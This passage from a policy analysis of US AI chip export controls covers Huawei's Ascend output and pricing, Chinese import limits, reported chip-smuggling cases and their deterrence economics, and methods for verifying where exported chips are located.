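Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300, a close relative of the GPU in GB300 systems, at about $40,000. It assumes $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, one of Huawei's newest AI chips. In September 2026 The Straits Times, in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, reported that Huawei had raised the 950DT's price by 60%. If Epoch AI's figure was the price before the increase, the new price would be $32,000. The table does not include switching costs.

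| What limits the buyer's work | 950DTs needed to match one B300 | Highest license cost worth paying, at $20,000 per 950DT | The same, at $32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 6.75 | $95,000 | $176,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 | $0 | $24,000 |

A six-month wait would cost the operator in the earlier Johor example about $7,200 per GPU in lost profit. That loss is small for a buyer that needs raw computing speed, as in training, but it could matter to one that mainly runs finished models. These figures probably make Huawei's chips look more competitive than they are, because Nvidia's better software gets more work out of each chip.

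The formula stops applying once a country has filled its quota. Its buyers can't legally get another American chip at any price, so a rival chip only has to be worth more to them than it costs. A quota therefore gives buyers a stronger reason to switch than a license requirement does, provided that rival suppliers have chips to sell.

### How many chips China makes

| Epoch AI's estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
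|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the estimates. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power, so all Chinese designers together would produce the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s.

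Huawei has still grown faster than it once planned. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gave an earlier target of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, enough for about 800,000 of Huawei's main chips, which now use two dies each.

Huawei is a small supplier next to Nvidia, but its output in 2026 equals almost 18 of the AI Diffusion Rule's country quotas. A country that wanted to double what its quota allows by buying Huawei's 950DTs, however, would need about 100,000 of them, nearly a third of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

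### What holds Huawei back

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as the TSMC process for Nvidia's next GPU. SMIC also takes around eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

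Wafers are probably not the tightest limit, though. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have enough capacity, with 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei has to share that capacity with rivals such as Cambricon, whose goal for 2026 was 500,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM. Half the chips Huawei makes this year use slower memory instead, and Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 contain Chinese HBM.

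Without foreign HBM, Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's expected output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provide would raise that to only 11%.

Huawei's newest chips are also weak for such recent designs. The 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which dates from 2022. It also has a lower TPP, the US measure of chip performance, than Huawei's own previous chip, the 910C. This is because Huawei shrank the dies, probably to get more working chips from each wafer. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100.

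Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, up to 8,192 in a system due this quarter. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version of Huawei's next chip will arrive three quarters early. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Software is part of the problem. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

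### What Huawei has sold abroad

Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half of this year's estimated output. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weak enough to export to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

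*Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Huawei had tried for more than a year to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal. No delivery has been publicly confirmed since. In 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand of its second-best chips, because it was making too few of the best ones.

Huawei has bid to build data centers for the Egyptian government with 2,008 chips, most of them from the 950 series. The State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Huawei's chips would supply at most 16 million TPP, about as much as 270 GB300-class GPUs. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, one Egyptian buyer could have received more than that from Nvidia in a year without a license. Egypt is on the D:4 list, so its buyers now need a license even for small orders.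 In this case, the quota system would have given Huawei less of an opportunity.

Malaysia is a more important test because it has so many data centers. In September its government was leaning toward Huawei for a $494 million national AI project, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, reported that the number of chips was unclear and that Malaysia had not announced a supplier. Even if Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000, less than 2% of Huawei's output this year. Huawei could supply a few such customers for prestige even while it was short of chips in China.

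Nvidia halted shipments there in November, which probably strengthened Huawei's case. ChinaTechNews' *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026) notes that nobody knows how long the halt will last.

### The US warning about Ascend chips

On May 13, 2025, BIS warned companies that using advanced Chinese AI chips, including certain Ascend models, risks violating US export controls. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists prison, fines and loss of export privileges among the possible penalties.

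The warning relies on an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from buying, using or servicing an item subject to US regulations while knowing that someone violated those regulations in connection with it. BIS reasoned that Chinese designers had probably used American software, or had their chips made with American tools, without the necessary license. A company in Cairo could then be liable for using a chip that never entered the United States.

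BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US rules, then changed this to a warning about risk. To establish a violation, BIS would therefore have to prove that a particular chip was subject to US rules, that someone broke those rules, and that the user knew, although the warning makes knowledge easier to prove. The warning named the 910B, 910C and 910D, but the same reasoning should apply to the 950, whose TPP of about 8,000 is well above the 4,800 threshold.

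The main risk for a country that wants to buy from both suppliers is losing access to Nvidia chips. Suppose a Malaysian operator plans to buy 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, each earning $14,400 a year, and is also considering 1,000 Ascend chips. If buying the Ascends creates a 5% chance of losing access to Nvidia, the expected cost is $7.2 million a year, or $7,200 per Ascend. An operator that can't get Nvidia chips anyway has much less to lose, so the warning is most effective with buyers that Washington still allows to buy them.

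China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. A Malaysian company that turned Huawei down and gave the warning as its reason could therefore face legal trouble in China.

In May 2025, a week after the BIS warning, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. By September 2026 the government was seriously considering the Ascend 910C, one of the models BIS had named, which suggests that the warning had become less of a deterrent.

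### How Beijing limits American chips

China also restricts purchases of foreign AI chips. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for China. In November 2025, according to press reports, officials told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The government hasn't published that order, so its current status is hard to confirm. *China AI Chips*, a blog post by the consultancy ChoZan, says the industry ministry has also put domestic AI chips on the official procurement list.

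Beijing has been stricter than Washington about the H200. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the American approvals released in November included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Chinese officials had told companies in July that they could buy a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for running models.

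By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow large imports, according to two people cited by AsiaOne. Together they would have over two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026. The number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in its latest quarter. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the sources overstated the number.

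Even a much smaller stockpile would show that Beijing accepts a real cost to reduce its dependence. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* describes a Heritage Foundation commentary arguing that China wants to remove Nvidia from its market eventually but needs the chips for now. That fits a policy of letting in some chips for training while reserving other work for domestic suppliers.

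China can also restrict materials that chipmakers need. It has required licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, since August 2023, and it banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In October 2025 it announced a much broader rule on rare earths, which go into the magnets and optics of chipmaking machines. The rule closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese license to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value, and Beijing would have reviewed uses in advanced chips case by case.

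Under the trade truce, Beijing suspended the rare earth rule until November 10, 2026, and the gallium and germanium ban until November 27. Both dates have passed. Beijing extended its suspension of controls on 16 American entities into January 2027, but it is unclear whether the extension also covers the materials.

### A "Third Way" for capped countries

Barath Harithas of CSIS argued in February 2025 that countries with quotas might choose neither Washington nor Beijing. They could pool their money to build a "functional, mid-tier" alternative that would not try to match Nvidia's best chips. It might include specialized chips for particular industries, or processors based on RISC-V, a free standard for the basic instructions a processor follows. Harithas expected countries to move away from the United States gradually rather than revolt openly.

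He thought the AI Diffusion Rule would hold only while three things were true:

- Complying cost less than switching.
- Other chips were too inefficient to serve even as a mid-range alternative.
- China's AI industry developed more slowly than Washington expected.

The resentment he described was real, but RISC-V is only an instruction set, and the plan still required someone to manufacture the chips. None of the capped countries had a foundry of its own that could make competitive AI chips, so they would probably have needed TSMC or Samsung, and memory from the same three companies that supply Nvidia. A powerful enough chip would then fall under the foreign direct product rule, no matter who had designed it.

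A chip below the control threshold would avoid that problem, but it would have to compete with cheap American chips that also need no license. Nvidia already sells millions of them. The "Third Way" is more plausible for software. Harithas pointed out that countries could build on China's open models, which anyone can download. Those models also run on American chips.

### Europe's plans

In 2025 the European Commission announced funding for AI data centers it calls "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. No European company makes a suitable chip. Europe's closest attempt at a substitute is DARE, a project launched in March 2025 to develop RISC-V processors for supercomputers and AI. Its budget is €240 million, roughly the price of 6,000 or 7,000 B300s.

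Governments often call a data center "sovereign" when it keeps data under local law. A stricter test is whether the data center could still expand if the United States stopped approving chip exports.

| Project | Source of the chips | If Washington refused all licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt's first "sovereign" AI data center | Nvidia | Existing chips would run, but the operator couldn't add more |
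| Germany's JUPITER supercomputer | About 24,000 Nvidia chips | Same |
| A powerful AI chip from a project like DARE | European design, probably a foreign foundry | The foundry might have to refuse the order |
| An Ascend cluster in Egypt or Malaysia | Huawei and SMIC | It could grow if Huawei had chips to spare |

Tanner's *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* describes the Egyptian project, which is separate from the one Huawei hopes to build. Only the Ascend cluster passes the test, and it shifts dependence from Washington to Beijing.

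Europe's main strength is ASML, which makes the lithography machines that every maker of advanced chips needs. This gives European governments bargaining power. Because the machines contain American parts, the US government also has leverage over them.

### Whether quotas speed up rivals

Harithas compares the quotas to the 2019 US sanctions on the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which pushed Beijing to become more self-sufficient. He argues that once a restricted market grows large enough, developing an alternative becomes worth the cost. Customers also improve a product by using it. Epoch AI describes how Chinese AI companies could find and help fix faults in Huawei's software, which could attract more users. Foreign customers would add to that effort.

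Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's lag to export controls, and CFR argues that those controls should stay. These controls restrict what Huawei needs to make chips, chiefly memory and lithography machines, so they reduce the supply of its Ascend chips. A quota on Malaysia or Poland, by contrast, doesn't limit Huawei's production and gives it more potential customers.

For now the extra customers make little difference to Huawei, because it can sell its entire output in China at rising prices. Quotas from 2025 to 2027 would probably have done little to speed up its production. Beijing's limits on the H200 also help Washington by keeping Chinese buyers on Ascends, which leaves fewer to export. If Beijing let in the chips waiting in Hong Kong, Huawei would have more Ascends to offer Egypt and Malaysia, though it would lose some sales at home.

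Huawei could become a stronger rival to Nvidia around 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Exporting a tenth of them would supply as much computing power as 24 to 36 of the 2025 country quotas.

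That date also depends on controls other than quotas. Huawei plans to stack logic dies in its AI chips from 2030, and most of the bonding tools it needs are not under export control. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. To ration finished chips into the 2030s, a government would have to restrict these tools as well, or raise its quotas before Huawei had enough chips to fill the gap.

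## Smuggling between zones

Chinese companies that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips can use Huawei's, rent Nvidia's abroad, or buy smuggled ones. Smuggling pays because zones create price gaps, and the widest is between China and nearly everywhere else. At $40,000 per GPU, an eight-GPU server is worth $320,000, so even a small cargo can be very profitable.

Sellers in China take little legal risk. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal there, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering the chips online.

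### Kinds of diversion

A common allegation is that a buyer lied about who would use the chips. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on controlling where chips can run, the indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork.

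When chips are resold after delivery, the paperwork may have been accurate when they shipped. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid license and later sends them to China.

Transshipment means sending goods through a third country, here to hide their destination. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The shipper had declared them as "computer components" and meant to send them elsewhere in Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar interception reported in October. In trade records from 2023 to 2025, the research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments that went through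 Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth only $13.4 million in total, which shows how little of the trade appears in open records.

A subsidiary can also buy for a parent that couldn't get a license. Because of the headquarters test, the buyer has to conceal the parent or arrange its ownership so that it legally has no parent. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report that Alibaba lent money to Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company, and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Grunewald says it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. But a lender isn't a parent company, so the loan alone would not make Megaspeed fail the test.

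### How many chips have reached China

The published totals all come from models built on fairly few known cases. Some totals are given in chips and others in H100 equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
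| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS extrapolated from known cases, and ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, so their estimates are not independent. Epoch AI also borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their computing power tripled because smugglers had switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

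Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways and combined the results. One starts from a list of alleged cases totaling about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Nearly 90% of that total comes from two cases, one involving servers made by the American company Supermicro (141,000) and the other involving chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed (111,000).

Readers can roughly reproduce the rest of the calculation by hand. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips. The midpoints of these ranges give about 190,000 H100 equivalents across all cases. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces the figure to about 150,000, and that only a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which raises it to about 600,000. Its full simulation gave a median of 530,000.

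The other method starts from the Chinese market. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The median estimate was 700,000.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI based the 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The rough calculation above also depends heavily on Megaspeed, and would fall to about 430,000 if none of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

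Customs records provide a partial check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $40,000 per GPU, the difference would buy 80,000 GPUs. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit, but a sixfold difference is large.

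Smuggled chips look important next to China's other sources:

| Source | H100 equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | Through 2025 |
| Nvidia H20s bought legally | 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| All legal imports and Chinese chips | About 1.2 million | Through 2025 |
| Chinese chips alone | About 1.1 million | 2026 |
| H200s that entered the mainland under US licenses | About 40,000 | December 2025 to early November 2026 |

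The last figure, which is Grunewald's, is about half the 80,000 H200s that Nvidia's reported sales to China could represent, perhaps because many of those chips stayed in Hong Kong or elsewhere outside the mainland.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling supplied roughly a third of China's computing power, equivalent to 13 country quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule. ChinaTalk's broader total for China is 2.8 million H100 equivalents, which would make the smuggled share about a quarter. Grunewald thinks smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies use remotely, often legally, together make up almost half.

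### Front companies and a server maker's staff

Some diversion begins inside the United States, where a buyer needs no export license. The Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department said they and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Federal agents seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from this case that, according to the plea deal, are believed to have reached China.

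Prosecutors in Florida allege that two men created a fake real estate company in Tampa as a front and sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Law enforcement stopped two other attempts, one involving 10 supercomputers containing H100s and the other 50 H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s.

The Supermicro case is much larger and allegedly involves the seller's own staff. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, on charges that he masterminded a $2.5 billion scheme. They did not charge Supermicro itself. The indictment alleges that employees sold servers to a front company that passed them on to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025.

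Prosecutors also say the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Grunewald notes that the reported buyer, a Bangkok firm called OBON, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and that Thailand had only a few hundred. Anyone reviewing the order could have compared those numbers before the servers shipped. BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer, but the indictment came long afterward.

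### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. According to Grunewald, Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. The Information, citing people familiar with a related Chinese company, reported that Megaspeed rented out its chips or physically shipped them to China.

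Megaspeed denies smuggling. In a December 2025 statement, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no violations. Nvidia later said that after visiting more warehouses it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't given the number. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to count its GPUs.

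Officials have confirmed that they investigated Megaspeed, but not that any chips were diverted. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

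In November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List with a presumption of denial, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS did not state that any diversion had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, who is not a relative. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

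NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the testimony as the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China, although Fortune had reported a similar admission to House investigators a day earlier. The admission settles whether smuggling happens, but it doesn't resolve the Megaspeed case or establish how many chips are involved.

What Nvidia knew is still in dispute. In May 2025, the month Commerce asked Nvidia about Megaspeed, Huang said publicly that there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Huang's defense is that Nvidia didn't know, and that a Republican senator is demanding the Commerce Department's letters to the company.

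Nvidia had also made Megaspeed an official Cloud Partner, a status that helps a company look trustworthy. Aperia, another Singapore company, was one of the first such partners in Southeast Asia. Aperia's chief executive now faces charges in Singapore and has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI lists that case as involving about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million.

### Cards, servers and racks

Large systems should be harder to smuggle than single cards. An Nvidia NVL72 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, needs liquid cooling and draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so few buildings can run one. It is worth about $2.9 million at $40,000 per GPU, and its owner would have trouble explaining its disappearance. A single card fits in an ordinary office computer, so a smuggler could sell it to almost anyone.

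The cases so far don't show that size has been much of an obstacle. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, far less than the alleged trade in complete servers. Besides the Supermicro and Earthmade cases, a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight GPUs, the total would be about 7,300 GPUs. Selling chips in servers may even help smugglers, because one false order can cover thousands of chips.

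Full racks may still be harder to divert. None of these cases clearly involves a complete NVL72, but that is weak evidence, because smugglers could get Blackwell chips in ordinary eight-GPU servers. There will be a better test if Nvidia sells most of its newest chips only in racks.

### What would deter a smuggler

A smuggler who cares only about money can estimate a deal this way:

Expected profit = (price premium × quantity) − costs − (chance of detection × penalty)

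Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million, a premium of $53 million, or about $26,500 per chip. If shipping, bribes and middlemen cost $5 million, $48 million of that premium would remain.

US law allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, or $100 million here. At Epoch AI's 25% detection rate, the expected civil penalty is $25 million, leaving the smuggler an expected profit of $23 million. That profit would fall to zero if the chance of paying the penalty rose to 48%.

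Penalties vary widely relative to the value of the sales. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over hard drives worth $1.1 billion sold to Huawei, or 27% of their value. In 2025 Cadence, a maker of chip design software, agreed to pay about $140 million over roughly $45 million of sales to a Chinese military university, or 3.1 times their value. Neither company smuggled AI chips, but the two cases give a realistic range for what companies pay. The table shows how likely a penalty would have to be to cancel out the expected profit from smuggling, assuming costs of 10% of the purchase price.

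| Deal | Premium | Penalty like Seagate's | Maximum civil penalty | Penalty like Cadence's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 chips bought for $180 million and sold for $230 million | 28% | 65% | 9% | 6% |
| 2,000 chips bought for $50 million and sold for $103 million | 106% | Not even 100% | 48% | 31% |
| One H200 server bought for $320,000 and sold for $850,000 | 166% | Not even 100% | 78% | 50% |

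The last row uses the price in mainland China at the end of October 2026. At that premium, current enforcement probably deters few people who care only about money.

Smugglers are also less likely to be penalized than detected. Epoch AI counts a case as detected if a journalist exposes it, but a dealer in Shenzhen may never face an American court. If only half of detected smugglers are penalized, a 25% detection rate means a 12.5% chance of being penalized.

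The threat of prison makes smuggling less attractive to people within reach of US courts. A manager at a California server company has far more to lose than a share of the profit, and a conviction can expose years of earlier deals. Seizures also discourage smuggling, because a smuggler who loses a shipment loses the purchase price as well as the premium. Prosecutors are therefore probably most effective when they target staff at manufacturers and the owners of American front companies, who are hard to replace.

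Governments can also change the premium. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips reached China in about three months, according to the Financial Times. Gray-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in July. Licensing more chips would cut smugglers' profits, but it would also give China more computing power, which the controls are meant to prevent.

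### Would a worldwide quota reduce smuggling?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* says the AI Diffusion Rule widened licensing partly to reduce smuggling. The rule might well have stopped the largest alleged schemes. The Supermicro servers were equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, nearly three times Thailand's quota of 50,000. The buyer would have needed a license long before reaching that total, and BIS officials could have asked where it planned to run the servers.

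However, most of that benefit comes from the license requirement. Since November 2026, BIS has required licenses for non-American companies in Thailand and Malaysia without setting a quota. A quota also limits the damage if a false buyer fools officials.

That limit is weaker than it looks. The quotas of about 150 countries added up to 7.5 million H100s, more than 11 times what Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved through 2025, so smugglers could have spread their orders among countries with quota to spare. They could also have used the small-order exemption, which let each eligible buyer receive about 1,700 H100s a year, almost exactly the number believed to have reached China in the Texas case. Matching the alleged Supermicro scheme that way would have taken 83 front companies, and each one would have increased the risk of getting caught.

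A quota would also have done nothing about chips bought in the United States under false pretenses, as in Texas and Florida.

The new price gaps would also have caused some smuggling between zones, for example from Germany to Poland. But if a quota raised Polish prices by a third, smugglers would earn a much smaller premium there than in China. With the same 10% costs and the maximum civil penalty, a 12% chance of having to pay the penalty would be enough to deter them. Higher prices in quota countries would also make chips more expensive for smugglers who buy there to supply China.

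A worldwide quota would probably have reduced the number of chips reaching China, but left BIS with more and smaller cases to find. Requiring licenses only for the main transit countries achieves much of that reduction with far fewer applications, but smugglers can move to countries where no license is required. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes requiring even exempt companies with good records to report every resale or relocation. These reports would help wherever the smugglers went, if someone checked them.

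## Verification, inspection and the capacity to enforce

To check a report that a chip has moved or changed hands, officials need to know where the chip is, who owns it and who is using it. Country quotas depend on the chip's location, the headquarters test depends on its owner, and the limit on renting to Chinese companies depends on its user. A Malaysian owner who keeps chips exactly where their license allows can still break the rules by renting enough of them to a company from Shanghai.

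*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten methods that the United States could have working within about a year. It rates site inspections, surprise requests to return a chip, and location signals as highly effective, and document checks as weak. The ratings are the two researchers' judgments, not test results, but they fit the known smuggling cases fairly well.

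### Sales records and certifications

An auditor can compare a license with the purchase order, the air waybill and the warehouse receipt, and look for a name or quantity that changes along the way. This comparison is fairly easy when Nvidia sells directly to a cloud company. But many chips pass through a server maker, then a large distributor such as TD Synnex or Ingram Micro, then one of many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald think it is impractical to track every chip that far, and expect document checks to work only against smugglers of low or moderate skill.

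A buyer's certification that its chips will stay in Thailand gives BIS little information about whether they will, though a false certificate makes the buyer easier to prosecute. Insiders may know more, and in May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower program at BIS, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. The alleged Supermicro scheme involved enough people that a reward might have persuaded one of them to report it.

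BIS's records also describe shipments, not buildings, and most companies don't have to keep inventory logs that BIS could compare with those records.

### A registry of chips

A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would update it after every sale or move. If two data centers reported the same serial number, officials would know that at least one report was wrong. A registry would also let BIS count the chips installed in a country directly instead of adding up licenses.

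BIS would still have to test the entries. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner whose chips are in Shenzhen would struggle to get one back to Kuala Lumpur in time. Honest operators already replace chips that fail. Staff at one American supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100s and H100s a year.

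The method suits older servers better than newer ones. An operator can remove one H100 from a server, but GB300-class GPUs share a module, so the operator would probably have to send more than the chip BIS asked for. Embassy staff would also need secure storage and enough training to spot a replica or a swapped serial number.

A registry limited to American exporters would not record chip resales abroad. To cover those sales, BIS would need reports from foreign resellers, and probably help from their governments.

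### Inspecting the building

An inspector visits the data center, picks racks at random and compares serial numbers with the inventory. The Supermicro indictment alleges that the defendants cheated this kind of check. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants set up non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers that had gone to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

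An inspector can guard against this by switching the machine on and checking the chip's identity electronically instead of relying on a sticker. Each advanced AI chip holds a secret cryptographic key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector uses the manufacturer's records to confirm which chip produced the signature.

Video inspections cost less. The operator can install fixed cameras, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack. The main risk is that AI can now generate convincing live video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing cameras within view of one another and adding laser scanners, so that anyone faking the footage has to fool several systems at once.

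International nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons program in the 1980s. Chip inspectors have an advantage because when chips leave a declared site, their absence is evidence. But this works only for declared chips. Inspectors in Malaysia won't notice that a server is missing if someone bought it in Texas and never declared it.

### How signal delay limits distance

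A chip can also help to prove its own location. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and replies, and the landmark times the exchange. Light travels about 200 kilometers through ordinary optical fiber in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

Maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

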